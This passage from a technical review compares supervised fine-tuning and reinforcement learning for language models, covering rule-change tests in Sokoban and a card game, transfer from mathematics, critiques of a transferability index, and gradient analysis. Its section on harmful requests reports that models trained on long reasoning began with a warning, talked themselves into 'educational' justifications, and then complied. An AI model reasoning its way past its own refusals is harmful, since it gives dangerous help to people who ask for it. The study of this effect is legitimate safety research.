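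The fake score also mixes obedience with competence, since a model that solves only 61 per cent of hands can't score much higher than that by ignoring the rule. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, avoid this by counting only the problems that a model solves when asked normally:

failure rate = P(usual answer under the changed instruction | correct answer under the usual instruction).

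One of their changed instructions asks for twice the correct answer, so the response to the problem about Roger's tennis balls should be 22. A response of 11 counts as a failure only if the model also answers 11 to the ordinary question. They tested instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models without fine-tuning them further. When told to choose a wrong option in a reading test for schoolchildren, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, still chose the right one in 96 per cent of the cases it could solve, compared with 4 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter model. The rate did not always fall with size. On one set of arithmetic problems, the largest model ignored the instruction more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did. Small models can thus ignore instructions without any narrow SFT, and a larger model might have been less affected by the training of Lin and colleagues than their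 two models were.

### Varied rules in the training prompts

Lin and colleagues blame the fixed prompts. If every training prompt gives the moves the same four names, a model can reach a low loss by learning which word goes with which grid, without using the sentence that defines the words. Training never penalises the model for ignoring that sentence.

They first tried to fix this by making the sentence necessary. In each Sokoban example, they replaced the names of the moves with four random words and stated in the prompt what each word meant. In the card game, they trained the models under several rules, such as counting all face cards as 8, counting them all as 9, or counting the jack as 7, the queen as 8 and the king as 9. The targets still contained no reasoning steps.

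This solved the problem in Sokoban. Qwen's success rates with the three sets of new names rose from 0 to between 84 and 92 per cent, and Llama's from 0 to between 85 and 91. Both fake scores dropped to 0. With the usual names, Qwen fell from 98 to 91 per cent and Llama from 92 to 91. In the card game with face cards worth 5, Qwen improved from 23 to 71 per cent and Llama from 0 to 64.

Lin and colleagues also tried to preserve the base model's ability to follow instructions without changing the data. They added a penalty to the SFT loss for moving the weights θ away from those of the base model:

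L = L_SFT + α ‖θ − θ_base‖².

With the penalty weight α at 0.5, Llama's success with renamed moves rose from 0 to between 48 and 67 per cent, but its success with the usual names fell from 92 to 77 per cent. In the card game, even a weight of 0.01 cut Llama's score under the training rule from 71 to 56 per cent, and the model solved only 17 per cent of hands when face cards counted as 5. These results support the view that SFT on fixed prompts erases an ability the base model had, but the penalty also makes the model learn the task more slowly. A KL penalty gave less consistent results. The KL results are also less reliable, because two of their three rows in the printed Sokoban results are identical for Qwen and Llama, probably due to a copying error.

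### Reasoning steps as training targets

The second remedy added chains of thought to the targets. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a newer model than the two they were testing, by RL on each game. They then sampled 16 answers from it for every training problem and kept the correct ones with their reasoning. For comparison, they trained Qwen2.5 and Llama by RL, using GRPO after a warm-up of ten SFT updates on the same kind of reasoning data. Without the warm-up, the models received almost no reward.

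They also added harder puzzles with a 10 × 10 grid, two boxes, or both. The table shows Qwen's success rates in Sokoban, in per cent.

| Training | Usual names | Renamed moves | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| SFT, answers, varied names | 91 | 84–92 | 53 | 33 | 9 |
| SFT, reasoning | 100 | 22–80 | 53 | 57 | 28 |
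| SFT, reasoning, varied names | 100 | 97–100 | 74 | 58 | 40 |
| RL | 90 | 55–76 | 34 | 36 | 10 |

Reasoning targets alone made Qwen much better at using digits and letters, but it still failed 78 per cent of the time with the mixed set of symbols. Combining the two remedies gave almost perfect scores with every set of names, well above the scores from RL.

Varied names did not help on the harder puzzles, and Qwen scored slightly lower on all three than after SFT on plain answers. This would be expected if the two problems are separate, because these puzzles use the usual names but require longer plans. Reasoning targets helped on puzzles with two boxes, but they lowered the score on the larger grid with one box unless the names also varied. The best model solved every ordinary puzzle but failed on 60 per cent of the hardest ones.

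### The original card rule

Chu and colleagues used the test that matters most for the dispute. Here are Qwen's success rates in the card game. In the last two columns, the hands contain a number from 14 to 19 and a fifth card, respectively.

| Training | All at 10 | All at 5 | All at 7 | All at 12 | 11, 12, 13 | Number from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 61 | 23 | 25 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
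| SFT, answers, varied rules | 78 | 71 | 70 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| SFT, reasoning | 95 | 90 | 90 | 85 | 86 | 80 | 26 |
| SFT, reasoning, varied rules | 96 | 93 | 93 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 29 |
| RL | 93 | 80 | 87 | 82 | 80 | 69 | 22 |

Varied rules helped greatly when the face cards took values of 5 or 7, but hardly at all when they took values above 10. If Qwen's only problem had been a habit of ignoring the rule, its scores should have improved on both kinds of test.

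Llama had both problems, and the first hid the second. After SFT on answers alone, it solved no hands under the original test rule, and its fake score of 68 per cent showed that it was still counting face cards as 10. Training on varied rules cut the fake score to 0 and raised success to 64 per cent when face cards counted as 5. Under the original test rule, success rose only to 6 per cent. Llama now seemed to read the new values but could rarely make 24 with them.

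The test with numbers from 14 to 19 supports the same conclusion. It requires no new value for the face cards, so a model can't fail it by ignoring a new rule, yet both models scored 4 per cent or less without reasoning targets. The error counts of Jin and colleagues, in which wrong numbers were rare, are also consistent with this conclusion.

The missing skill may be searching for a formula. Four cards with values from 1 to 10 can form at most 715 different sets of values, so 10,000 training hands must repeat many of them. A model that gives only the answer could read the values and recall a formula that worked for the same set in training. This would still work when face cards count as 5, because the sets are familiar, but it would fail with an 11 or a 12, which never appeared in the training hands. Lin and colleagues did not test for this kind of recall, so it remains a conjecture. A chain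 of thought lets the model search instead, by writing down the values, trying a combination, checking the total and trying again.

Training on reasoning targets raised Qwen's score under the original rule from 6 to 86 per cent and Llama's from 0 to 86, even though every training prompt still set face cards at 10. A fixed prompt is therefore not enough by itself to cause the failure. Prompt diversity raised Qwen's score by one percentage point and Llama's by six on the original study's own card rule, although Lin and colleagues write that it "effectively resolves" the instruction-following failures in that study.

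Their explanation may still account for part of the original result. During further SFT, the model could have counted the jack as 10 more often, causing the drop that Chu and colleagues saw in the card game, while weak arithmetic kept the scores low from the start. Fixed prompts could well explain the collapse in text navigation too, since the new rule there required only a different word, but Lin and colleagues did not run that task.

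Reasoning steps also matter for RL. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long chains of thought. With short answers, RL reached only 15.0 per cent under the new card rule. Jin and colleagues, who also used short answers, applied GRPO to 16 SFT checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B, and none of the resulting models exceeded 20 per cent. With chains of thought, the same base model reached 80 per cent after RL and 86 after SFT. The studies differ in their test hands and training settings, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points. In this game, whether the model reasons before answering seems to matter far more than whether it learns from targets or rewards.

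### The comparison with RL

One objection is that training on many rules makes the test rule less novel. The original claim was about models that had seen a single rule, and a model trained on hundreds of invented names has practised exactly what the Sokoban test requires. Lin and colleagues can reply that the test names were still unfamiliar. The model had trained on random words, and it could use digits and punctuation marks only if it had learned to look up whatever names the prompt defined, which is generalisation in the ordinary sense.

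However, this comparison of SFT with RL is fair only if both methods get varied prompts. The code release of Lin and colleagues lists RL data with fixed prompts and with varied prompts, and the paper does not specify which the RL runs used. If the RL prompts were fixed, RL should be compared with SFT on reasoning alone. In that comparison, Qwen's Sokoban scores after SFT were 73 per cent with letters, 80 per cent with digits and 22 per cent with mixed symbols. After RL they were 76, 69 and 55 per cent, so neither method has a clear advantage. The objection does not apply to the score of 86 per cent under the original card rule, because that model trained on only one rule.

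A more serious difficulty is that the reasoning targets came from a newer model that had learned each game by RL, so reward had already selected the reasoning that SFT then copied. The SFT models had this teacher's worked solutions throughout training, whereas the RL models had them only for the ten warm-up updates. The experiment does show that a supervised loss can pass on a skill that works under new rules, which is evidence against the idea that SFT memorises because of the form of its loss. But the experiment doesn't show that developers could have obtained the skill without RL. Hou and colleagues examine the wider question of how much of RL's benefit such data can transfer.

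Lin and colleagues also chose which checkpoints to report by averaging success over all the tests except the fake ones. This inflates the scores, because a developer normally can't test on the new rules when deciding when to stop training, and performance can peak only briefly. But Lin and colleagues used the same procedure for every method, and no choice of checkpoint could plausibly turn 7 per cent into 86. Selection or chance could explain the six-point difference between SFT on reasoning and RL under the original card rule, so those two results are best read as roughly equal.

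Some of the RL runs were weak. After RL, Llama solved only 43 per cent of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, so its scores of 10 to 28 per cent with renamed moves are poor evidence about how well RL generalises. The reward may have contributed to the weak results, because it gave 1 point for the move in the expert solution and 0.1 for any other properly formatted answer, although a Sokoban position often allows more than one good move. RL therefore favoured the expert's move over other good ones, as SFT does, and lost one of its usual advantages. Lin and colleagues regard the instability of RL as a reason to prefer SFT, which is a fair practical point but a separate issue from how well RL generalises.

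The comparison between SFT and RL changes little without the Llama runs in Sokoban. RL brought Qwen to 90 per cent on ordinary Sokoban puzzles and both models above 90 per cent in the card game under the training rule. In all three of these cases, SFT with both remedies did better than RL on every changed rule. RL did better only with Llama on five-card hands, scoring 37 per cent against 23 per cent for SFT with both remedies.

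### Other tasks and other models

Two games and two models are a narrow base, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Other experiments bear on each half of their explanation.

Supervised fine-tuning with a fixed prompt doesn't always make a model more sensitive to wording. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) used a single instruction to train models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, and measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of a model's performance across several paraphrases of the instruction. Fine-tuning reduced sensitivity by 54 to 71 per cent in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and made no clear difference at 8 billion. This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' result, because a paraphrase leaves the right answer unchanged. A model that ignored the instruction would perform the same on every paraphrase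 and fail only when the instruction's meaning changed, so robustness to rewording doesn't show that a model can follow a changed rule.

RL can also make a model depend on the prompt format used in training. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) reports that Llama 7B, trained by RL on household tasks in a text game, succeeded 90 per cent of the time with its training format and between 72 and 79 per cent with three others. Those losses are far smaller than the collapse in Sokoban, but the new formats did not change the rules of the game.

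Ren and colleagues compare the effect of reasoning steps more broadly. They trained three base models on the same 20,480 mathematics problems, once with long chains of thought and once with only the short worked summary and answer that followed them. The traces came from Qwen3-32B, a general model that they had not trained specially for the task, though its original training included RL. The table gives percentage scores on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on IFEval, the test of instruction following.

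| Base model | AIME24, long reasoning | AIME24, short solutions | IFEval, long reasoning | IFEval, short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 66.0 | 17.0 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.7 | 13.3 | 56.6 | 63.7 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 16.7 | 5.0 | 46.9 | 52.6 |

In all three models, long reasoning greatly improved performance on hard problems but left instruction following somewhat worse than short solutions did. IFEval tests whether a model meets requirements such as length and format, which is different from applying a changed card value. But the pattern agrees with the Sokoban results, in which reasoning targets alone did not make Qwen reliable with new names, and varied names alone did not help it solve harder puzzles.

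## Training on mathematics and testing on other subjects

The card game and Sokoban tests change the rules of a task the model was trained on. Researchers also train models in one subject and test them in others, which measures transfer and retention. The training subject is usually mathematics, because a program can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that RL on mathematics tended to improve performance in other subjects, while SFT often harmed it. Ren and colleagues replied that some supervised models look bad because their training stopped too early.

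### An audit of open models

Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open models fine-tuned for reasoning with their starting models. Four of the twelve benchmarks consist of mathematics problems. Four require other kinds of reasoning: GPQA-Diamond (a selection of the GPQA science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming), ACPBench (planning) and HeadQA (examinations for health professionals). The remaining four need little reasoning: IFEval (following instructions), CoQA (conversational questions about a passage), MC-TACO (common sense about time) and HaluEval (spotting invented information).

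To sum up the results, they defined a Transferability Index. The relative gain on a benchmark is

(score after fine-tuning − score before) ÷ score before,

and ΔR is the average relative gain over a group of benchmarks. The two indices are

TI_other = 100 × ΔR_other ÷ ΔR_maths and TI_non = 100 × ΔR_non ÷ ΔR_maths.

If fine-tuning raises mathematics scores by 50 per cent on average and other reasoning scores by 10 per cent, TI_other is 20. If mathematics scores rise and the other scores fall, the index is negative.

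The printed TI_non was negative for all nine SFT models and positive for five of the six RL models. However, seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned models, whose scores had further to fall, while all six RL models began as pre-trained ones. On IFEval, OpenThinker2-7B, an SFT model, fell from 80.0 to 47.7 per cent, and SimpleRL-7B, an RL model, rose from 47.4 to 48.4. The first change counts as a heavy loss and the second as a slight gain, although the two models finished with almost the same score.

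### The same problems with two training signals

To remove such differences, Huan and colleagues fine-tuned one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they generated solutions with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only those with correct answers. They made one data set with Qwen3-32B's thinking mode on, so that it wrote a long chain of thought before each answer, and another with the mode off. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and 16 rollouts per problem. SFT ran for 1.5 epochs to match the 140 steps of RL. The table gives scores in per cent.

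| Benchmark | Base model | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME25 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
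| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

RL improved on the base model in every row. SFT with thinking nearly matched RL in mathematics and on GPQA-Diamond, but it made the model worse at programming and much worse on all four non-reasoning tasks.

Two of the paper's printed averages for the other reasoning tasks don't match these scores. RL's four scores average 51.0, not the printed 60.0, and the scores for SFT without thinking average 44.1, not 45.2. RL therefore leads SFT with thinking by 5.7 points on these tasks, rather than the 14.7 points calculated from the printed averages.

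The losses on the non-reasoning tasks may also overstate how much the SFT models forgot. Huan and colleagues ran the same tests on the finished Qwen3-14B, whose thinking mode users can switch on or off. It scored 90.5 per cent on IFEval and 70.7 on HaluEval with the mode off, but 42.9 and 5.5 with it on. Both modes use the same weights, so forgetting can't explain the difference. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. A score of 5.5 suggests that the grading program found no usable answer in most responses. The IFEval score of 42.3 after SFT with thinking is almost the same as the finished model's score in thinking mode and could have the same cause.

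That explanation doesn't cover everything. The model trained without thinking also fell to 41.4 on IFEval. In one example from Huan and colleagues, the task is to repeat a request word for word and then write a resignation email. The RL model did both. The SFT model discussed the instructions for thousands of tokens, repeated itself and never wrote the email, which is a failure under any scoring method.

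### Recomputing the Transferability Index

On other reasoning, the index gives SFT without thinking a value of +741.5 and RL a value of +79.6, although RL scored higher on three of the four benchmarks. The table of scores shows where the first figure comes from. The average relative gain in mathematics was

ΔR_maths = (0.231 + 0.398 + 0.278 − 0.186) ÷ 4 = 0.180,

and on GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench, ACPBench and HeadQA, in that order, it was

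ΔR_other = (0.143 − 0.209 + 5.477 − 0.069) ÷ 4 = 1.335.

Dividing the second by the first gives 7.415, or an index of +741.5 as a percentage. Almost all of this comes from ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 69.3. Without that benchmark, the index would be −25. The index is also large because the gain in mathematics was small. If mathematics had improved as much as it did under RL, the same gains elsewhere would give an index of 76.

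The base model scored 10.7 per cent on ACPBench, and all three fine-tuned models scored between 65 and 70. The gain in planning ability is probably smaller than this rise. The questions are multiple-choice, and guessing among a few options would give more than 10.7 per cent, so the base model was probably not answering in the required form.

The printed TI_other for SFT with thinking is 68.6, which looks like a copying error because it is identical to the model's ACPBench score. Calculated from the scores, the index is 85.7 for this model and 83.9 for the RL model, which reverses their order. On the non-reasoning tasks, SFT without thinking did less harm than SFT with thinking, with an average score of 29.0 against 21.1. The index makes it look about six times as harmful (−250.2 against −41.2) because its gain in mathematics was much smaller.

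The audit has similar problems. Its highest TI_non, +104.5, belongs to a small RL model with 1.5 billion parameters. The base model scored zero on both AIME tests, so the formula would require dividing by zero, and the printed value matches a calculation that leaves those tests out. About 80 per cent of the gain comes from CoQA, where the score rose from 0.3 to 1.3 per cent, while the model got slightly worse on IFEval. Two 32-billion-parameter models have almost the same index, −6.8 for DAPO-Qwen (RL) and −6.7 for LIMO (SFT). DAPO-Qwen lost 24.0 points on IFEval and LIMO lost 3.2, but DAPO-Qwen's much larger relative gain in mathematics hides the difference.

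The audit also contains one matched pair, an RL version and an SFT version of General-Reasoner. Both started from Qwen3-14B-Base and were trained on 232,000 examples from many subjects. The printed TI_non for the RL version is +38.9, but the value calculated from its scores is about −6. The RL version still scored far higher than the SFT version on IFEval, at 72.0 per cent against 31.7.

The index therefore shows at most the direction of change, and only when mathematics improved substantially and no starting score was close to zero. The individual scores are better evidence for RL. Without ACPBench, the average on the other three reasoning benchmarks rose by 9.5 points under RL and by 0.9 under SFT with thinking, and fell by 0.9 under SFT without thinking.

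RL doesn't always transfer this well. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared open RL models with their base models and also ran RL on single domains. Performance improved greatly on tasks similar to the training data. Gains on other tasks were inconsistent and could vanish in domains that required a different pattern of reasoning.

Huan and colleagues attribute the advantage of RL to smaller changes in the model, which they measured with KL divergence and other metrics. A later version of their study, published in 2026 as *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, instead identifies on-policy training as the main cause of transfer, whether the signal is a reward or a supervised target. If that is right, the difference they first found between SFT and RL arose partly because SFT used a teacher's answers while RL used the model's own.

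### Eight epochs instead of one

Ren and colleagues trained the same base model on the 20,480 long solutions described earlier, which also came from Qwen3-32B. After one epoch, transfer was similarly weak. The MATH500 score rose from 77.8 to 90.5 per cent, but the GPQA-Diamond score rose only from 41.8 to 44.6, and the IFEval score fell from 64.2 to 54.3.

Training then continued to eight epochs. In the main run, the score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent and the score on LiveCodeBench from 37.5 to 55.1. (The paper's detailed results list the base model at 41.8 on GPQA-Diamond.) The next table shows averages over three runs with different random seeds. One epoch is 80 steps, and the last column gives the average GPQA-Diamond answer length in tokens.

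| Step | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 41.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 40.3 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 46.1 | 42.0 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 93.4 | 51.7 | 48.2 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 94.9 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 63.4 | 54.5 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

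Ren and colleagues call this pattern "dip and recovery". The low point came a quarter of the way through the first epoch, when answers had become more than twenty times as long. Answers were limited to 32,768 tokens, so many probably ran out before reaching a conclusion. On one geometry problem, the model at step 40 derived an equation it couldn't solve, repeatedly wrote that it was stuck and used up its tokens. At step 640 it made an arithmetic error on the same problem, got a different result with a second method, found the faulty step and corrected it.

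Mathematics scores recovered almost at once, and the LiveCodeBench score was slightly above its starting level by step 40. The IFEval score took about four epochs to recover, and after eight it was about four points above its starting level. A researcher who stopped after one epoch would conclude that SFT had damaged instruction following.

But short training doesn't fully explain the results of Huan and colleagues. Their SFT run processed about 70,000 solutions in roughly 140 updates. At the same stage, measured in either solutions or updates, the runs of Ren and colleagues scored about 60 per cent or more on IFEval, while the model of Huan and colleagues scored 42.3. On HaluEval, after one epoch, Ren and colleagues found a rise from 54.7 to 76.0 per cent, whereas Huan and colleagues found a fall to 2.3. Differences in testing probably explain much of this. Ren and colleagues removed the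 chain of thought before scoring IFEval and sampled answers with some randomness. Huan and colleagues used greedy decoding on IFEval and HaluEval, which can make a model more likely to repeat itself.

The recovery also appeared when the model was trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 or on programming problems. After eight epochs on programming, the model scored 66.9 per cent on LiveCodeBench, 60.3 on AIME24 and 62.5 on GPQA-Diamond. In other model families, reasoning recovered more reliably than instruction following. After training on the mathematics data, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B rose from 31.6 to 50.2 per cent on GPQA-Diamond but fell from 55.2 to 42.3 on IFEval.

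### Repetition and overfitting

Longer training means both more updates and more passes over the same examples. To separate the two, Ren and colleagues fixed the number of updates at 640 and varied the rest.

| Training examples | Passes | Examples per update | AIME24 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0 | 46.8 | 45.4 | 59.8 |
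| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |

The first two runs processed the same total number of examples, but the model trained for eight passes over a small set scored 13 points higher on GPQA-Diamond than the one trained for a single pass over a set eight times as large. This is surprising if one expects repetition to favour memorisation at the cost of generalisation. Slack and Al Moubayed found that word-for-word copying rises steeply over the first few epochs, so the first model may well have memorised more of its training set. Ren and colleagues didn't measure copying, but whatever the first model memorised didn't prevent transfer. The third run did best, but it also processed eight times as many examples as either of the others, so its lead can't be due to variety alone.

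Training can still go on too long. In a stress test, Ren and colleagues trained for 16 epochs under each of three learning-rate schedules. With the original learning rate, which decayed towards zero, GPQA-Diamond stayed at 63.3 per cent and LiveCodeBench ended at 58.0. When the rate stayed constant, the reasoning scores held up fairly well but IFEval fell to 60.9, below the base model. When the constant rate was doubled, performance rose and then fell on most tests. LiveCodeBench reached 51.3 per cent after four epochs and ended at 30.9, below the base model's 37.5, and AIME24 fell from 56.7 to 37.0 over the same period. The early dip also appeared under constant rates, so the decaying schedule didn't cause it.

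### An early dip and an early peak

Jin and colleagues saw nearly the opposite pattern in the card game, where accuracy under the new rule peaked early in SFT and then declined. The results don't necessarily conflict, because only the card game's test contradicts its training data. Each further training hand with a jack teaches the model to count the jack as 10, but the test requires 11. Mathematics solutions don't contradict the correct answers to chemistry questions, so further training on them doesn't reinforce wrong answers in the same way.

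The targets also take different amounts of time to learn. A card-game answer is a few short lines, and Llama soon learned the format. A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, and a model may learn to write at length well before it learns when to check a step or stop. In between, it does badly on almost everything.

The two curves may show different parts of the same process. Llama solved no hands at checkpoint 10, when most of its attempts were in an invalid format, so the card game had an early low point as well. Ren and colleagues saw a late decline under their harshest schedule. But they never tested their models under a changed rule that conflicts with the training data, so their results don't show that longer training would prevent the forgetting Jin and colleagues measured.

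### Four sets of training data

Longer training helped only with suitable data. Ren and colleagues compared four training sets of about 20,000 examples each. The first two were the long reasoning and the short solutions from their earlier comparison. The third paired the same problems with human-written solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection. Many of these solutions are brief or skip steps.

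The fourth set came from Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 7 and 8 can reach 29 with 3 × 7 + 8. Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions, again with long reasoning. The table gives the scores of Qwen3-14B-Base in per cent.

| Training data | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
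| None (base model) | 77.8 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Long reasoning | 95.1 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Short solutions | 82.4 | 48.3 | 40.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath | 74.8 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Countdown | 91.5 | 53.0 | 43.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

Training on NuminaMath made the model worse in every column, including mathematics, and eight epochs brought little or no recovery. An experimenter who used only this dataset would conclude that SFT doesn't generalise. Ren and colleagues attribute the harm to the low quality of the solutions. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in the source of their solutions. The short solutions came from a model in the same family as the base model, so they were probably closer to what the base model would have written.

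The Countdown result is the most striking because the game closely resembles the card game of Chu and colleagues. After SFT on short answers, their Llama model's skill didn't transfer even to new card values. But SFT on Countdown with long reasoning raised the AIME24 score of a different model, Qwen3-14B-Base, from 14.7 to 41.7 per cent and also improved its science and programming. Countdown contains no geometry, chemistry or code, so the gains must have come from a way of working, such as trying a combination, checking it and going back, which the model could apply to knowledge it already had.

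InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B but weaker at mathematics, and it gained much less from training on Countdown. Its MATH500 score rose from 53.7 to 54.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues conclude that the procedures help only a model with enough knowledge to use them. Even Qwen3-14B scored slightly lower on IFEval after training on Countdown.

### Weaker models

Ren and colleagues also trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the long mathematics solutions. Here are each model's percentage scores before and after training, and the average length of its answers on GPQA-Diamond after training.

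| Parameters | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 58.9 → 56.2 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 28,200 |
| 4 billion | 70.8 → 86.2 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 18,800 |
| 8 billion | 76.8 → 90.1 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 14,000 |
| 14 billion | 77.8 → 95.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 9,000 |

The smallest model got worse even at mathematics. It seems to have stayed in the phase that the largest model left within the first epoch or two, and many of its answers must have reached the token limit. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early and then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached the limit. On the same problem, the 14-billion-parameter model checked each candidate and then stopped.

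To see what the small model had failed to learn, Ren and colleagues compared the probabilities that the two trained models assigned to the same eleven training solutions. The larger model's advantage was greatest at words that mark a change of direction, such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait". The small model predicted the routine calculations fairly well, but not the points where the teacher reconsidered.

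The small model's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 22.0 to 33.7 per cent, so Ren and colleagues go too far in describing its gains as marginal or negative on all benchmarks. With the short solutions as targets, its score on GPQA-Diamond also rose, from 14.3 to 27.1 per cent. Each GPQA-Diamond question has four options, so 27.1 per cent is about what guessing would give. For a model this weak, these benchmarks partly measure whether it finishes its answers, and that is probably all that improved on GPQA-Diamond.

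### Harmful requests

Training on long reasoning also made the models more likely to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave them 300 such requests from HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark, and had GPT-4.1 grade the replies. For Qwen3-14B, the share of requests that produced a fully harmful answer rose from 20.0 to 53.7 per cent after SFT on long reasoning. After SFT on short solutions, it was 23.3 per cent. Both training sets used the same mathematics problems and contained nothing harmful, so the content of the problems can't explain the difference.

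The trained models often began with a warning, then argued in their chain of thought that the request might serve an educational purpose, and finally complied. A program flagged answers whose chain of thought contained more than two such phrases. It flagged 6.3 per cent of the base model's answers, 31.0 per cent after SFT on short solutions and 67.3 per cent after SFT on long reasoning. Across the checkpoints of the long-reasoning run, this share rose and fell almost exactly with the share of harmful answers. Long texts offer more chances to match, so length may explain part of the difference between the training sets.

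Ren and colleagues suggest that the models learned to persist when they meet an obstacle, and that when a request is harmful, the obstacle is their own tendency to refuse. This would also be generalisation, though an unwanted kind. Ren and colleagues didn't run the safety test on models trained by RL, so the result doesn't show whether the decline in safety is specific to supervised training.

### SFT and RL in the same study

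The main experiments of Ren and colleagues don't include RL. They show that SFT can transfer to other subjects, which refutes the claim that it only memorises, but not whether it transfers better or worse than RL. Ren and colleagues compare the two directly in an appendix. They started again from Qwen3-14B-Base and ran GRPO on the same problems, with the same number of updates and limit on answer length. They tried two versions of an added reward for correct formatting.

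| Training | AIME24 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on long reasoning | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| GRPO, format reward for correct answers only | 19.7 | 51.2 | 44.0 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
| GRPO, format reward for all answers | 17.0 | 49.3 | 43.1 | 69.4 | 69.7 |

In Ren and colleagues' comparison, SFT did better than RL on every reasoning test, but the RL runs were weak. They reached 19.7 per cent on AIME24, whereas Huan and colleagues brought the same base model to 55.7 per cent with GRPO. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO is sensitive to reward design and that they did not match total computation, and they don't claim a general advantage for SFT. The SFT model also learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, whereas the RL model had only the correct answers.

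In a comparison of the better run from each study, the SFT model of Ren and colleagues scored higher than the RL model of Huan and colleagues on GPQA-Diamond (63.3 per cent against 57.7) and LiveCodeBench (55.1 against 40.6), and about the same on IFEval (68.9 against 70.0). The two studies used different problems and testing methods, and even the base model, before fine-tuning, scored 37.5 per cent on LiveCodeBench in one and 29.7 in the other. The comparison is too loose to rank SFT and RL, but it does not suggest that good transfer from mathematics requires a reward.

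## How a reward and a supervised target change the model differently

In most of these comparisons, SFT and RL differed in three ways: who wrote the answers, whether training made wrong answers less likely, and how much weight likely and unlikely answers received. Researchers have tried to find out which of these differences matters through mathematical analysis and by changing one at a time.

Suppose a base model answers a question with A, B, C or D, with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. A and B are both correct, just as two different formulas can make 24 from the same cards. A verifier rewards both, but an SFT data set may contain only B, which the model rarely gives.

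### The SFT gradient as a policy gradient

Training moves the weights along a gradient, written ∇, which is the direction that raises a quantity fastest. For a prompt x, SFT follows ∇ log π(y* | x), where y* is the target answer and π(y* | x) is the probability the model gives it. RL follows the average of r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) over answers y that the model samples, where r(x, y) is the reward. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that the SFT gradient is a special case of the RL gradient.

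They start by writing the SFT gradient as a sum over all possible answers, with a factor 1[y = y*] that is 1 for the target and 0 for everything else:

∇ log π(y* | x) = Σ 1[y = y*] ∇ log π(y | x).

Multiplying and dividing each term by π(y | x) changes nothing:

= Σ π(y | x) × (1[y = y*] ÷ π(y | x)) × ∇ log π(y | x).

A sum weighted by π(y | x) is an average over answers sampled from the model, so

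∇ log π(y* | x) = E [(1 ÷ π(y | x)) × r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)],

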